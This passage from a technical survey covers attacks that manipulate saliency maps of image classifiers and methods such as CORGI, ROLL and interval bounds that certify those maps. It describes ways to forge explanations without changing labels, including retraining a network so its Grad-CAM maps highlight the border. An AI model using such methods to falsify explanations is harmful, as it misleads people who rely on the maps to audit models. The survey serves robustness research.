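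(w·δ) · g″(w·x) / g′(w·x).

With δ = ε·sign(w), the product w·δ equals ε times the sum of the absolute weights. If w has length 1 and its n weights are equal in size, each has absolute value 1/√n and the sum is √n. An image with 10,000 values is then ten times as vulnerable as one with 100. This agrees with the finding that small CIFAR-10 images were harder to attack than ImageNet images.

Dombrowski, Alber and colleagues (2019), in *Explanations can be manipulated and geometry is to blame*, showed that an attacker can choose the new map freely. They perturbed a photograph of a dog until its map looked like the map of a cat, and another image until its map showed a sentence saying that the explanation was manipulated. Their attack minimises

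‖h(x) − h_target‖² + γ‖g(x) − g(x₀)‖²,

where h is the map, g the network's output, x₀ the original image and γ a weight. The first term pulls the map towards the target and the second holds the output in place. They attacked 100 images for each of six kinds of map on VGG-16. All the labels survived, and the outputs typically moved by about 0.001.

The geometric explanation starts from the set of all images with the same class score as the original. They form a surface in the space of pixel values, and the gradient is perpendicular to it. An attacker who moves along the surface keeps the score constant, while the gradient turns wherever the surface bends. In a ReLU network the surface consists of flat pieces that meet at sharp edges, so the gradient turns abruptly at an edge. For a softplus network, Dombrowski and colleagues prove that

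‖h(p) − h(p₀)‖ ≤ |λ_max| · d(p, p₀) ≤ β · C · d(p, p₀).

Here h is the gradient scaled to length 1, λ_max the strongest curvature in the neighbourhood, d the distance along the surface, and C a constant that depends on the weights. The bound grows in proportion to β. As β goes to infinity, the softplus turns into the ReLU and the bound becomes infinite, so the theorem guarantees nothing for the ReLU network. It does suggest leaving the classifier unchanged and computing the map from a copy with β around 1. When Dombrowski and colleagues attacked these smoothed maps directly, the resulting maps resembled the target much less. *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps* changes the training instead. Adversarial training alone made gradient maps sparser but could make them less stable by one measure, and smoothing the feature maps during training restored stability.

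In a ReLU network, the scores of a class activation map are continuous, piecewise linear functions of the pixels, so curvature can't explain why the map is fragile. The top-k set changes when a position outside it overtakes one inside, which depends on how large the lead is and how fast it shrinks as the pixels change. The lead can shrink quickly when the input has many dimensions. If its slope averages only 0.05 in absolute value across the 6,912 values in a traffic-sign image, the absolute slopes add up to about 346, and a lead of 0.5 can vanish at an ℓ∞ radius of about 0.0014.

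### Attacks with less access

Recent attacks need less knowledge of the model. Babadi and Karimipour attack the heatmaps of CLIP, which score each patch of an image by its similarity to a text such as "bench". Their attack makes some patches more similar to another text, such as "ground", and penalises any change in the label. In one comparison, it used 400 steps and limited the perturbation to four grey levels. The perturbations partly carry over to related models, so an attacker without the exact model can still do some damage. When the perturbations were designed on the large CLIP model, the top regions before and after the attack shared 47% of their union. The figure was 63% when perturbations designed on a smaller model were applied to the large one.

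Their explanation of why the attack works is less convincing. They credit the part of the objective that targets the heatmap, but in their own test the heatmap changed more without that part (an overlap of 0.72) than with the full objective (0.79).

*EXIAA* (Pesce, Wei and Mengaldo, 2025) describes an attack that uses no gradients. The attack takes an image that the model assigns with high confidence to the original image's second most likely class, and computes its saliency map. It then blends the most important pixel values of that image into the original with a small weight. With a weight of 0.06 and the top 10% of values, the attack changed the gradient map of a vision transformer by 75%, measured as the total absolute change relative to the original map, while random noise changed it by 41%. On ResNet-18, a convolutional network, the figures were 61% and 52%, so noise alone produced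 most of the effect. For another kind of map, noise caused slightly more change than the attack when only 1% of the values were altered.

These attacks show how many people could tamper with a map, but they don't narrow the gap between a certificate and the true radius. Narrowing it requires finding the smallest damaging perturbation, and an attacker with full access to the network has the best chance of doing that. Other attacks change the network instead of the image, so a certificate doesn't cover them. In *DiffGradCAM*, Piland, Sweet and Czajka (2025) retrain a network so that its Grad-CAM maps highlight the image border while its accuracy stays the same. A certificate for the retrained network could correctly show that a map is very stable under changes to the image, even though the map highlights the border.

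### CORGI against the attack

Gu and colleagues' traffic-sign network has four convolutional layers with 8, 8, 16 and 16 filters, and it classified about 92% of the test images correctly. They compared CORGI with the attack on 100 random images of "priority road" signs and 100 of "no entry" signs, keeping k at 15. They used CORGI to compute a certified radius for each image. They found the attack radius by binary search for the smallest ε at which the attack succeeded, running the attack for 300 steps of ε/10 at each ε they tried.

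They also changed the attack slightly so that it returns the image that shares the fewest top-15 positions with the original, because CORGI certifies the set and not the total score. They dropped the condition that the label stay the same.

| Sign | Images | Dropped (ratio of 20 or more) | Median ratio of attack to certified radius |
|---|---|---|---|
| Priority road | 100 | 1 | 4.7 |
| No entry | 100 | 8 | 5.0 |

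Gu and colleagues describe the dropped images as outliers with an abnormally large attack radius. The attack probably failed on them, although a very loose certificate would produce the same ratio. Including them would hardly change the medians. For the "no entry" signs, the median would move up about four places in a ranking of 100. Including them would affect any claim about the worst case, however, since 8% of the "no entry" signs have a gap of at least 20. Five other classes, also with 100 images each, gave similar distributions.

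The median ratio of about 5 depends as much on the network as on the method. For CNN-Cert's label certificates, the same ratio was about 3 for a four-layer digit network and almost 12 for an eight-layer network, so a CAM certificate for a deeper network would probably be much further from the attack.

Within one image, the radius depends strongly on the choice of k. Gu and colleagues varied k from 1 to 50 and found that both the certified radius and the attack radius rose and fell with the score gap, the difference between the k-th and (k+1)-th scores. The nine-position map from the start shows why. Its scores in descending order are 9.0, 7.5, 6.0, 5.5, 3.0, 2.0, 1.5, 1.0 and 0.5. If every score can move by up to m, no top-k score can fall below a score outside the top k as long as m is at most half the gap. For k = 3, the gap is 0.5, so m can be up to 0.25. For k = 4, the gap is 2.5, so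 m can be up to 1.25, five times as much.

Gu and colleagues suggest choosing k where the gap between consecutive ranked scores is large. This is sensible for a single map, because a boundary between two nearly equal scores means little, but it makes images harder to compare. If an engineer picks the best k for each sign, a large average radius may reflect the choice of k as much as the stability of the maps, so the engineer should set the rule for choosing k before the test.

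Raising k₂ in the relaxed certificate has a similar effect, and the same map shows why the first few extra places help most. With k = 3, the weakest member of the top 3 scores 6.0, and each extra place replaces its closest rival with a weaker one:

| k₂ | Score of the rival | Largest safe movement m |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 5.5 | 0.25 |
| 4 | 3.0 | 1.50 |
| 5 | 2.0 | 2.00 |
| 6 | 1.5 | 2.25 |
| 7 | 1.0 | 2.50 |

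The first extra place removes the only close rival. The remaining rivals come from the background of the map, where scores differ little, so adding more places helps little. In a real network the curve should flatten even more, because the bounds on the scores tend to widen faster than the radius grows.

### A radius below one grey level

The certified radius of 0.0009 for the "no entry" sign is only 0.23 of a grey level if pixel values run from 0 to 1. Gu and colleagues don't state the range, but their binary search between 0 and 1 is consistent with it.

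An 8-bit image stores only whole grey levels, so two different images of the same size differ by at least one level, or 0.0039, in some value. The certified region around the sign therefore contains no other 8-bit image of 48×48 pixels. For someone who stores images in this format and feeds them to the network unchanged, the certificate guarantees only that the same file will give the same top 15.

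A better proof of the same statement can't solve this. The attack succeeded at 0.002, about half a grey level, so the true radius is below that, and no sound method can certify all changes of up to 0.0039 for this image and k. The attacked image isn't an 8-bit image either. Rounding it to whole levels would erase the changes below half a level and nearly double the largest ones, and the top 15 might or might not survive. A useful guarantee for stored images would have to consider only whole-level changes or allow positions to drop a few places in the ranking.

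Fractions of a level occur when software shrinks a larger photograph. Suppose each of the 48×48 values is the average of nine stored pixels. Changing one of the nine by one level moves the average by 0.0004, and changing two in the same direction moves it by just under 0.0009. The certificate would then cover one-level changes to any two pixels in every block of nine, which is well below ordinary camera noise.

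### Where the ratio comes from

Part of the gap comes from CNN-Cert's loose bounds on each layer's output. When it certifies a predicted label, these bounds make the certified radius less than half of the true radius, even on a two-layer network. Nobody has published such a comparison for a class activation map (CAM).

Another part of the gap arises after the layer limits are computed, because CORGI bounds each position of the map separately. Suppose two positions have scores 2 + t and 1 + t, where t depends on the perturbation and lies between −1 and 1. The first score ranges from 1 to 3 and the second from 0 to 2. CORGI's test fails because the first score's lower limit (1) is below the second's upper limit (2), although the first score is always exactly 1 higher. The test would pass only if t stayed within ±0.5, but the order holds however large t gets, so the certified range falls short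 by an unlimited factor. Both ranges are exact, so better layer limits wouldn't help.

The attack accounts for the rest of the gap, because its objective doesn't match the property that CORGI certifies. Breaking the certificate only requires one position to overtake another, but the attack tries to lower the sum of all the top scores. In the nine-position map, the top three are A (9.0), B (7.5) and D (6.0), and E is next at 5.5. Suppose raising one pixel value by t lowers A and B by t each and raises D by t/2. The sum of the three falls by 1.5t, so the attack raises the pixel, and B drops to E's level at t = 2. Lowering the pixel instead would bring D down to E's level after a change of only 1. The attack radius is therefore 2, while the true radius is 1. An attack that reduces the smallest lead directly would find the better perturbation.

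Gu and colleagues report that more search steps made little difference. The search had therefore converged, though possibly not on the best perturbation. Starting from several random points, or targeting one pair of positions at a time, might still give a smaller radius.

CORGI certifies the ReLU network, but Gu and colleagues replaced the ReLU with a softplus for their attack, and they note that the map in the attack is therefore the softplus network's map. A CAM doesn't need this substitute, because its scores already have useful derivatives in a ReLU network. The description of the attack doesn't mention retesting the perturbed image on the ReLU network. Without that step, the attack radius, including the 0.002 for the "no entry" sign, is only approximately an upper bound on r*. The difference should be small when β is large.

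Two further runs could show how much each cause contributes to the gap. Bounding the differences between saliency scores directly, with the same linear relaxations of the ReLUs, would show how much comes from bounding each score separately. Refining the result with an exact verifier would then show how much comes from relaxing the layers. Any remaining gap would be due to the attack failing to find the worst perturbation.

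### Bounding the lead

Bound propagation avoids the looseness of bounding M(p) and M(q) separately if it starts from their difference, M(p) − M(q), which is a weighted sum of 32 feature values, 16 at p and 16 at q.

The subtraction has to come first. Suppose both scores contain the same hidden value h = ReLU(y), with y between −1 and 1, so that they are 2 + h and 1 + h. If the method subtracts the scores first, h cancels and the lead is exactly 1. If it bounds the scores first, it uses the lower line y for h in one score and the upper line 0.5(y + 1) in the other. The difference of the two bounds is

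(2 + y) − (1 + 0.5y + 0.5) = 0.5 + 0.5y,

which falls to 0 at y = −1. Separate intervals also give 0. Keeping the linear formulas is therefore not enough, because the method has already used two different lines for the same value. With the same lines, a bound on the lead is never worse than the difference of two separate bounds, since subtracting early can only remove terms that would otherwise each take their worst value.

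The traffic-sign map has 8,415 leads to bound, but CORGI's separate limits already settle most of them, because they settle every pair in which the lower limit of p is at least the upper limit of q. In the nine-position map with k = 3, if every score can move by 1.2, the separate limits settle all 18 pairs except B against E and D against E. A combined method would compute the 576 pairs of limits as CORGI does, then bound the lead only for pairs that those limits don't settle. At a radius slightly above CORGI's, few pairs should need this second step.

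### What current verifiers could tighten

A lead also has a form that general verification tools can handle. *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN*, a 2026 tutorial, defines the task of α,β-CROWN as proving that F(x) > 0 for every x in a box. For a saliency map, F is the lead of p over q, and the box contains all images within ℓ∞ distance δ of the original. The verifier computes a linear lower bound on F. If this bound is positive throughout the box, the proof is complete. Otherwise the verifier splits the box and tries again on the parts, processing tens of thousands at once on a graphics processor.

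Splitting the input box suits control problems, where a network may have only a few inputs. For an image with 6,912 values, halving the range of each value once would produce 2^6912 boxes. Splitting on whether a ReLU is on or off is more promising for images, because a small perturbation can switch only some of the ReLUs.

*The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) lists 13 tools, with α,β-CROWN again in first place. Several of α,β-CROWN's techniques address losses that occur in CORGI. It tunes its bounds for each problem, so it could choose the lines that suit each lead. It also adds cutting planes, extra inequalities that exclude impossible combinations of ReLU states. A year earlier, Kaulen and colleagues reported an addition that discards parts of the problem that can't contain a violation and narrows the inner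 limits on the rest. This addition cut the running time by more than half on one group of control problems.

For smaller networks, α,β-CROWN can pass the problem to an exact solver. CORGI's network is small by current standards but still has 55,296 ReLUs. At a radius near 0.001, most of them probably stay on or stay off over the whole box, and a solver needs to branch only on the others. It may therefore be possible to compute r* exactly for some traffic signs, which would show how much of the gap comes from a loose proof and how much from a weak attack.

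Running time would still be a constraint. The competition's rules give 3.6 minutes per problem as an example of a time limit. If each of the 8,415 leads took that long, checking one radius for one image would take three weeks, and the binary search needs about 14 radii. The filter on pairs would make the method practical.

The competition has also tightened its rules for attacks, and CORGI's comparison would benefit from similar rules. When a tool reports a counterexample, the organisers run that input through a fixed copy of the original network. They accept it as proof of a violation only if the output breaks the property with no tolerance. If the output breaks it only within a tolerance of 0.0001, the tool gets its points, but the result can't overrule another tool's proof. Ladner and colleagues point out that rounding errors can still decide cases very close to the boundary. This would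 affect a CAM whose k-th and (k+1)-th scores are almost equal, where even the original top-k set may depend on the software that computes it.

### Evidence from transformer attention

Bounds on how far one score leads another have already worked for the attention weights in transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens, and each attention head gives every token a set of weights that determine how much information it takes from the others. Researchers often read these weights like a heatmap. In *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability*, Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026) certify that the token with the highest weight still has the highest weight when the network's inputs change slightly.

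The softmax function turns raw scores into weights and preserves their order, so it is enough to prove that no other token's raw score overtakes the top token's. Each raw score is a product of two vectors that both depend on the input. The method writes the top score's lead over another score as a polynomial in the perturbation, so that terms the two scores share can cancel, and then bounds the polynomial. The table gives the percentage of cases certified at a fixed ε. An attack that combines random sampling with gradient steps gives an upper limit on that percentage, since no method can certify a case that the attack has broken.

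| Model and layer | ε | Polynomial bounds | Survived the attack | Linear bounds (CROWN) | Intervals |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small synthetic model, first layer | 0.02 | 85.0 | 85.0 | 72.5 | 57.5 |
| BERT-tiny, second layer | 0.002 | 92.5 | 95.0 | 51.2 | 3.8 |
| GPT-2, first layer | 0.001 | 70.2 | 72.7 | 43.5 | 52.3 |
| GPT-2, second layer | 0.001 | 47.9 | 78.1 | 0.2 | 26.9 |
| GPT-2 medium, second layer | 0.0005 | 41.1 | 90.9 | 0.8 | 10.7 |

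The gap is very small in the first layer of GPT-2, where the proof and the attack together leave only 2.5% of cases undecided. They leave 30% undecided in the second layer and about 50% in GPT-2 medium, where each sample takes about 2,700 seconds.

The results for the second layers are also weaker as proofs. To carry the perturbation through a layer, Zhang, Huang and colleagues approximate the layer by a linear function and bound the error. They have a provable bound, but in practice they use a smaller one, estimated from samples and multiplied by a safety factor. They found no counterexample in 450 tests, but a sampled estimate can miss the worst case, so only the first-layer figures are strictly certificates.

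The polynomial method also keeps products of inputs that linear bounds have to approximate, so it is uncertain how much of the improvement comes from bounding the leads. A CAM has no such products, and linear bounds on its leads would already let shared terms cancel. The experiments suggest that preserving the dependence between two scores is generally useful, but they can't be used to predict the gain for CORGI.

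For other questions about attention, such as the total weight on a group of tokens, the method also uses the fact that the weights add up to 1. Suppose three weights lie between 0.45 and 0.7, between 0.25 and 0.5, and between 0.15 and 0.4. Taken separately, these limits allow the second weight to exceed the first, since 0.5 is more than 0.45. But the three lower limits add up to 0.85, which leaves only 0.15 to distribute. The second weight can therefore be at most 0.40, which is below the first weight's lower limit of 0.45. The scores of a CAM have no fixed sum, so this argument doesn't apply to them.

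The way of reporting does carry over. At a fixed radius, either the proof succeeds for an image, the attack succeeds, or neither does. Gu and colleagues could have kept the nine traffic sign images they dropped if they had counted this way. An image whose attack failed would have been certified if the proof succeeded and undecided at that radius otherwise, instead of producing an extreme ratio.

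## Certifying gradient-based maps through the backward pass

CORGI can bound a class activation map because the class weights stay fixed after training and only the feature values depend on the image. In a gradient map, each pixel's score is a derivative of the class score, and that derivative depends on the image in a way that is harder to bound.

The backward pass computes the derivative layer by layer, from the class score down to the pixels. At each layer it multiplies by the layer's weights, and at each ReLU it multiplies by 1 if the ReLU's input is positive and by 0 otherwise. Because this factor jumps when that input crosses zero, the bounds on the output can be tight under a very small perturbation while the bounds on the derivative cover its whole range.

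With several layers, the backward pass also multiplies uncertain quantities by each other. Suppose the derivative arriving at a ReLU lies between 2 and 3. If the ReLU may be on or off, the product lies between 0 and 3. This range is three times as wide, and it feeds into the next layer down. Gu and colleagues do not have to bound such products for a CAM.

### The region where no ReLU switches

Lee, Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola (2019), in *Towards Robust, Locally Linear Deep Networks*, avoid both problems by asking how far an image can move before any ReLU switches on or off. The activation pattern records which ReLUs are on. As long as it stays the same, the network is a linear function of the pixels, so its gradient is constant and the map cannot change.

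Let z be the input to one ReLU for the original image x, and ∇z its gradient with respect to the pixels. Within the region, the ReLU's input for another image x′ is

z(x′) = z + ∇z · (x′ − x).

The fastest way to bring this to zero is to move straight along the gradient or against it, which takes an ℓ2 distance of |z|/‖∇z‖₂. Each ReLU thus restricts the region to one side of a flat boundary, and all the boundaries together enclose a convex polyhedron. The largest ℓ2 ball around x that fits inside has the radius

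r = min |z| / ‖∇z‖₂,

where the minimum runs over all hidden units. The formula also works for units in deeper layers. Their gradients depend on which earlier units are on, but no earlier unit switches before the image reaches the nearest boundary.

An example network takes two pixel values, x₁ and x₂, and has two hidden units and the class score f = 2·ReLU(z₁) + ReLU(z₂). The input image is x = (0.5, 0.5).

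| Unit | Input to the ReLU | Value at x | Length of the gradient | Distance to the boundary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | z₁ = 3x₁ + 4x₂ − 2.5 | 1.0 | 5 | 0.2 |
| 2 | z₂ = 5x₁ − 12x₂ + 2.2 | −1.3 | 13 | 0.1 |

Unit 1 is on and unit 2 is off, so the gradient of f is 2·(3, 4) = (6, 8) and the second pixel is more important. The certified radius is 0.1. Just beyond that distance in the direction of unit 2's gradient, unit 2 switches on and adds (5, −12) to the gradient of f. The gradient becomes (11, −4), so the first pixel is now more important. The score f is continuous at this boundary because unit 2's output starts from zero.

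For ℓ∞ perturbations, the sum of the absolute derivatives replaces the Euclidean length. The distances are then 1/7 ≈ 0.143 and 1.3/17 ≈ 0.076, so the ℓ∞ radius is 0.076.

The activation pattern is fixed up to exactly this radius, but the top-k set may be stable over a much larger one. The minimum includes units that contribute almost nothing to the class score and units whose switching changes the gradient but not the ranking. In a large network, some unit is nearly always close to zero, which makes the radius small. On a four-layer network for MNIST handwritten digits, Lee and colleagues found a median ℓ2 radius of 0.0006. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, that is equivalent to changing one pixel by about 0.15 of a grey level.

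They therefore trained networks to have larger regions. Their method, ROLL, adds a penalty for each hidden unit,

‖∇z‖₂² + C · max(0, 1 − |z|),

which is small when the unit's input is far from zero and changes slowly with the pixels. The median radius rose to 0.0092 at the same accuracy of 98%, and to 0.0297 at an accuracy of 97%. A radius of 0.0297 covers a change of one grey level in each of 57 pixels. In the less accurate model, some images of similar digits, such as a 1 and a 7, ended up in the same linear region. Every class score then has the same gradient for both digits, so a gradient map can't show what distinguishes them.

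The formula requires the gradient of every hidden unit. Lee and colleagues compute these gradients without backward passes. They freeze the activation pattern, which makes the whole network linear, and feed in an all-zero image plus one image for each pixel value, with a 1 at that position and zeros elsewhere. Subtracting the results for the all-zero image from those for each other image gives the derivatives. This would take 6,913 forward passes for the traffic-sign network, which is feasible, although the method doesn't directly handle that network's max-pooling layer. It would take about 268,000 for photographs of 299×299 pixels.

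Lee and colleagues considered that too computationally intensive for Caltech-256, a collection of photographs, so they measured gradient changes on an 18-layer residual network instead. ROLL reduced the median of the largest change found in the gradient from 1,118 to 1,047, about 6%. This was a much smaller improvement than on the digits.

### Intervals through both passes

Guaranteeing a map against perturbations large enough to switch a ReLU requires bounds on the network's derivatives. Wicker, Heo and colleagues (2022) compute these bounds with interval arithmetic in *Robust Explanation Constraints for Neural Networks*. A forward pass gives a range for the input to each ReLU. If the range is entirely positive, the ReLU's derivative is 1; if it is entirely negative, the derivative is 0; otherwise it lies between 0 and 1. A backward pass then multiplies these derivative ranges back through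 the network to bound the gradient at each pixel.

For this they need a rule for multiplying two matrices when both are uncertain. Write A_c for the matrix of midpoints of A's ranges and A_r for the matrix of their half-widths, and likewise for B. Every possible product AB then lies within

A_c B_c ± (|A_c| B_r + A_r |B_c| + A_r B_r),

where the bars mean absolute values, entry by entry. To derive the rule, write A as A_c plus a deviation of at most A_r, do the same for B, and multiply out. Each of the three error terms bounds one of the products that contain a deviation.

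The rule's interval always contains the true range but can be wider than necessary. Suppose we multiply a number between 1 and 3 by a number between 2 and 4. The midpoints are 2 and 3, and both half-widths are 1. The rule gives 6 ± (2 + 3 + 1), or 0 to 12, while the true range is 2 to 12. Wicker and colleagues accept the wider intervals because the whole computation takes only about as much work as four forward passes.

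The result is a lower and an upper limit for each pixel's derivative, which together form a box containing every reachable map. In the two-pixel example, an ℓ∞ perturbation of up to 0.08 can switch unit 2 on but can't switch unit 1 off. The box therefore runs from 6 to 11 for the first pixel and from −4 to 8 for the second. Except exactly at the boundary where unit 2 switches on, only two maps can occur, (6, 8) and (11, −4). The box contains impossible maps, such as (11, 8), because it limits each derivative separately even though the same unit changes both.

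Wicker and colleagues use the box to rule out two kinds of attack, and measure the distance between maps by the mean squared error:

- In a targeted attack, the attacker wants a particular map. The closest map in the box is the target with each value moved to the nearest limit if it lies outside the range. If even this map is further from the target than a threshold τ, no attack can succeed.
- In an untargeted attack, the attacker wants any map that differs enough from the original. The most distant map in the box takes, for each pixel, whichever limit is further from the original value. If its distance is at most τ, no attack can succeed.

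Suppose the target is (0, 10). The closest map in the box is (6, 8), with a mean squared error of (36 + 4)/2 = 20, so the certificate holds for any τ below 20. For an untargeted attack, the most distant map is (11, −4), with an error of (25 + 144)/2 = 84.5, and the certificate holds only if τ is at least that large.

Neither test concerns the top-k set, but CORGI's test could use the same box. It would compare the smallest possible absolute derivative inside the set with the largest possible one outside it. In the example, the second pixel's absolute derivative could be as low as 0 and the first pixel's as high as 11, so the test would correctly fail.

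### Six datasets and a price in accuracy

Few ordinary networks pass these tests, because the ranges widen at every layer in both the forward and backward passes. Wicker and colleagues therefore add the total width of the box to the training loss. The penalty is zero when the gradient is constant over all allowed perturbations, so it pushes the network towards being linear around each training image.

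Two of the six datasets, *Adult* and *German Credit*, are financial tables. For these, the attacker tries to push gender, a sensitive attribute, into the five most important features. The other four contain 28×28-pixel images, and the attacker tries to move the map into a small square near a corner.

On MNIST, accuracy fell by about 2% for every 0.01 added to the perturbation size used in training. For fully connected networks, Wicker and colleagues could then prove that no image produces a map concentrated in a corner. On three medical datasets, they trained with perturbations of 0.01 and tested with 0.025, which is more than six grey levels. Accuracy fell by 3% on PneumoniaMNIST (chest X-rays), 5% on DermaMNIST (skin conditions) and 20% on BloodMNIST (blood cells). On BloodMNIST, the share of certified images rose from 0 to 73%.

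On PneumoniaMNIST, the standard network resisted most attacks, but none of its maps could be certified. Either stronger attacks exist or the intervals are too loose to prove stability, and the experiment doesn't show which. Other training methods allowed some maps to be certified, but fewer than resisted attack, and those tests used smaller perturbations.

The radius of 0.025 is much larger than the 0.0009 that CORGI proved for a "no entry" sign, but it guarantees a weaker property. A map can change a lot without moving into a corner. For untargeted attacks on MNIST, the worst-case map could be up to twice as long, as a vector, as the original. The map (11, −4) is only 1.17 times as long as (6, 8), so it would fall within that limit even though the ranking of the two pixels has reversed.

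The widths can also be misleading. On PneumoniaMNIST, the average width was 10.2 after standard training and 0.026 after training for certified labels, and the penalty on the box reduced it by about another factor of 100. Part of such a reduction can come from shrinking all the network's gradients. That doesn't stabilise the ranking, and software that rescales the map before displaying it would undo the effect.

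The same interval rule can also cover changes to the network's weights, which most certificates do not. Wicker and colleagues certified maps on the medical images against changes of up to 2.5% in every weight. This would protect against slight tampering, but an attacker who retrains the network can change the weights by more than that.

The largest networks tested had just over half a million parameters. The method as published doesn't handle pooling or batch normalisation, and on a network like VGG-16 the intervals would be too wide to prove anything useful. Tighter bounds could replace the intervals but would take more computation.

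### An upper bound that assumes smoothness

Wang and Kong (2023), in *A Practical Upper Bound for the Worst-Case Attribution Deviations*, avoid the layer-by-layer losses by approximating the map itself. If g(x) is the map of image x and H the matrix of its derivatives, a small perturbation δ changes the map by about Hδ. The length of that change is at most

ξ_max · ε

for any δ of ℓ2 length up to ε, where ξ_max is the largest singular value of H, the greatest factor by which H can stretch a vector. For ℓ∞ perturbations, they use ε·√(Σ|P_ij|), with P = HHᵀ. If H simply multiplies the first pixel's change by 3 and leaves the second unchanged, the ℓ2 bound for ε = 0.1 is 0.3. The ℓ∞ bound is 0.1·√(9 + 1) ≈ 0.32, which the perturbation (0.1, 0.1) reaches exactly.

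Both bounds hold only if the map is a linear function of the pixels throughout the allowed region, which Wang and Kong explicitly assume. H is zero almost everywhere in a ReLU network, so they replace the ReLU with softplus to compute it. Even then, H describes the map only near the original image.

In the two-pixel example with softplus and β = 10, the bound for an ℓ2 perturbation of 0.15 is about 0.004. But moving the image by 0.15 along unit 2's gradient switches that unit almost fully on and changes the map by about 13. The bound is too small because unit 2 is so firmly off at the original image that it has almost no effect on H.

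Wang and Kong tested their bounds with more than 10 million attacks, mostly on networks trained to be robust. The plain ℓ2 bound failed for up to 6.2% of the attacked maps, depending on the network. They then added a correction factor, which compares the predicted change with the actual change in the direction that H stretches most. No attacked map exceeded the corrected bound or the ℓ∞ bound. But in the two-pixel example, the correction would raise the bound to at most 2.3, far below 13.

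The bounds are useful as estimates. For gradient maps on one robust CIFAR-10 network, the average change under an ℓ∞ attack was 0.41 and the average bound was 0.85, a ratio of about 2. That compares well with CORGI's ratio of 5, but CORGI's radius is proven and Wang and Kong's bound is not, although it survived 10 million attacks.

### Proving the label from the map

Le, Gurfinkel and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Robust Saliency Maps*, reverse the usual question. Instead of asking whether nearby images have similar maps, they ask whether all images with a given gradient map must have the same label. They call this property saliency-robustness:

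if map(x) = m, then label(x) = c, for every input x.

In the two-pixel network, the map (6, 8) occurs only when unit 1 is on and unit 2 is off, so the score is f = 2z₁, which is positive. If the network returns "no entry" whenever f is above 0, every image with this map gets that label, and the property holds. If the threshold is 1, the property fails, because the image (0, 0.7) has the same map as the original image but a different label. Its score is 0.6, and the original's is 2.

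Le and colleagues combined two formal verifiers, Marabou and CROWN, to prove or disprove the property, and tested the method on a synthetic dataset and MNIST. They report that gradient maps were surprisingly effective at certifying the predicted label.

Saliency-robustness could hold even if every map were extremely fragile, because it allows a perturbation to change a map completely as long as the old and new maps each occur with only one label. It therefore can't replace a certified radius, though it does link the map to the decision, which a radius doesn't do.

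*Verifying Explanations for Neural Networks* (Le, 2024) is motivated by a limitation of ordinary robustness proofs, which cover only minuscule parts of the input space. Adding a condition on the activation pattern made it possible to verify larger regions. Larger networks still caused scaling problems, so Le built a distributed solver.

### What a Grad-CAM certificate would need

Grad-CAM's weights are averaged derivatives of the class score. In a network with the final layers that CAM requires, these weights are constant and CORGI's proof applies. But VGG-16 has a max-pooling layer and two hidden layers of ReLUs after its last feature maps, so Grad-CAM's weights can jump as the input changes. A certificate for VGG-16 would have to bound the weights and the features together.

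Take the earlier example of a CAM with weights 2 and −1. Position A has the features 3 and 1, and position B has 2 and 1. With fixed weights, CORGI's separate limits guarantee that A stays ahead as long as no feature moves by more than 1/3. Now let each weight also move by up to 0.2. If the features can move by up to t,

L(A) = 1.8(3 − t) − 1.2(1 + t) = 4.2 − 3t,

U(B) = 2.2(2 + t) − 0.8(1 − t) = 3.6 + 3t.

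A is now certain to stay ahead only up to t = 0.1. Much of this loss is avoidable, because both positions use the same weights at any moment. A's lead is the sum of each weight times the difference between the two features. The differences are 1 and 0, and each can move by 2t, so the lead is at least

1.8(1 − 2t) − 1.2 · 2t = 1.8 − 6t,

which stays non-negative up to t = 0.3. Bounding the lead directly is therefore more valuable for Grad-CAM than for CAM, where it makes no difference in this example.

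Most of the components already exist. CNN-Cert can bound the features, and a method from Shi and colleagues could bound the weights more tightly than intervals do. They extend the network with a second graph that uses the inputs to the ReLUs to compute the network's derivatives, then enclose each ReLU's derivative between linear functions of its input. A Grad-CAM certificate could use the same construction for the layers after the last feature maps, but would still have to multiply the resulting weights by the features.

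A simpler method would combine Lee and colleagues' idea with CORGI. It would first find a radius within which no ReLU or max-pooling choice after the last feature maps can switch. The weights are constant within that radius, so CORGI's test applies unchanged. But VGG-16 has 8,192 hidden units in those layers, and a single one near zero could make the radius very small.

The certificate also depends on how the class score is defined. Selvaraju and colleagues take the derivative of the score before the softmax function turns scores into probabilities. *Explanation-Guided Adversarial Training for Robust and Interpretable Models* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) uses the derivative of the probability instead. The resulting weights change with the image even in a network with CAM's special final layers, so a certificate for one version wouldn't cover the other.

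As of December 2026, no published method appears to give a deterministic certificate for Grad-CAM maps. The closely related *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) describes how to extract circuits, smaller subnetworks that provably behave like the full network under small perturbations, and applies this to a GTSRB classifier. Grad-CAM maps of a traffic sign before and after a perturbation of 0.001 suggest that one such circuit's focus is more stable. However, the proof covers the circuit's output and not the maps, which are only illustrative.

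### Training for proofs and training for measured stability

ROLL and the box penalty both change the network to make a proof easier. Two methods from 2026 are designed only to make maps change less under attack, and they work on much larger networks.

In *Improving Adversarial Robustness of Attribution via Implicit Regularization*, Mehrpanah, Gamba and Azizpour (2026) train networks with a large learning rate. Large steps keep training from settling at weights where small changes sharply increase the loss. They argue that the resulting networks also have less curvature with respect to the pixels, so their gradients change more slowly. Their theorem relies on idealised assumptions and holds on average over the randomness of training, so it gives no bound for any particular network or image.

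They measured sensitivity as the largest distance an attack could create between two maps after scaling both to length 1. These are their results for ResNet-50 on Imagenette, a ten-class subset of ImageNet:

| Training | Accuracy | Sensitivity of the gradient map |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 77% | 0.61 |
| Large learning rate | 83% | 0.10 |
| Explicit curvature penalty | 84% | 0.11 |
| Adversarial training | 78% | 0.21 |
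| Smoother activations, added after training | 10% | 0.00 |

The large learning rate doesn't slow training, while the explicit penalty makes it about four times as slow. The last row shows the risk of relying on stability alone, because its maps are perfectly stable but come from a network that does no better than chance. On a vision transformer, the large learning rate reduced sensitivity only from 0.11 to 0.07 and didn't reliably stabilise maps made from the transformer's attention weights.

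Chen and colleagues train a network to resist changes in its Grad-CAM map. For each training image, they search for a perturbation that increases the classification error, then penalise the changes it causes in the prediction and the map. They also reward maps that match a reference region. Training takes 16% longer. Because the search targets classification error, the network is never trained on the perturbations that would damage the map most, which an attacker could find by targeting the map directly.

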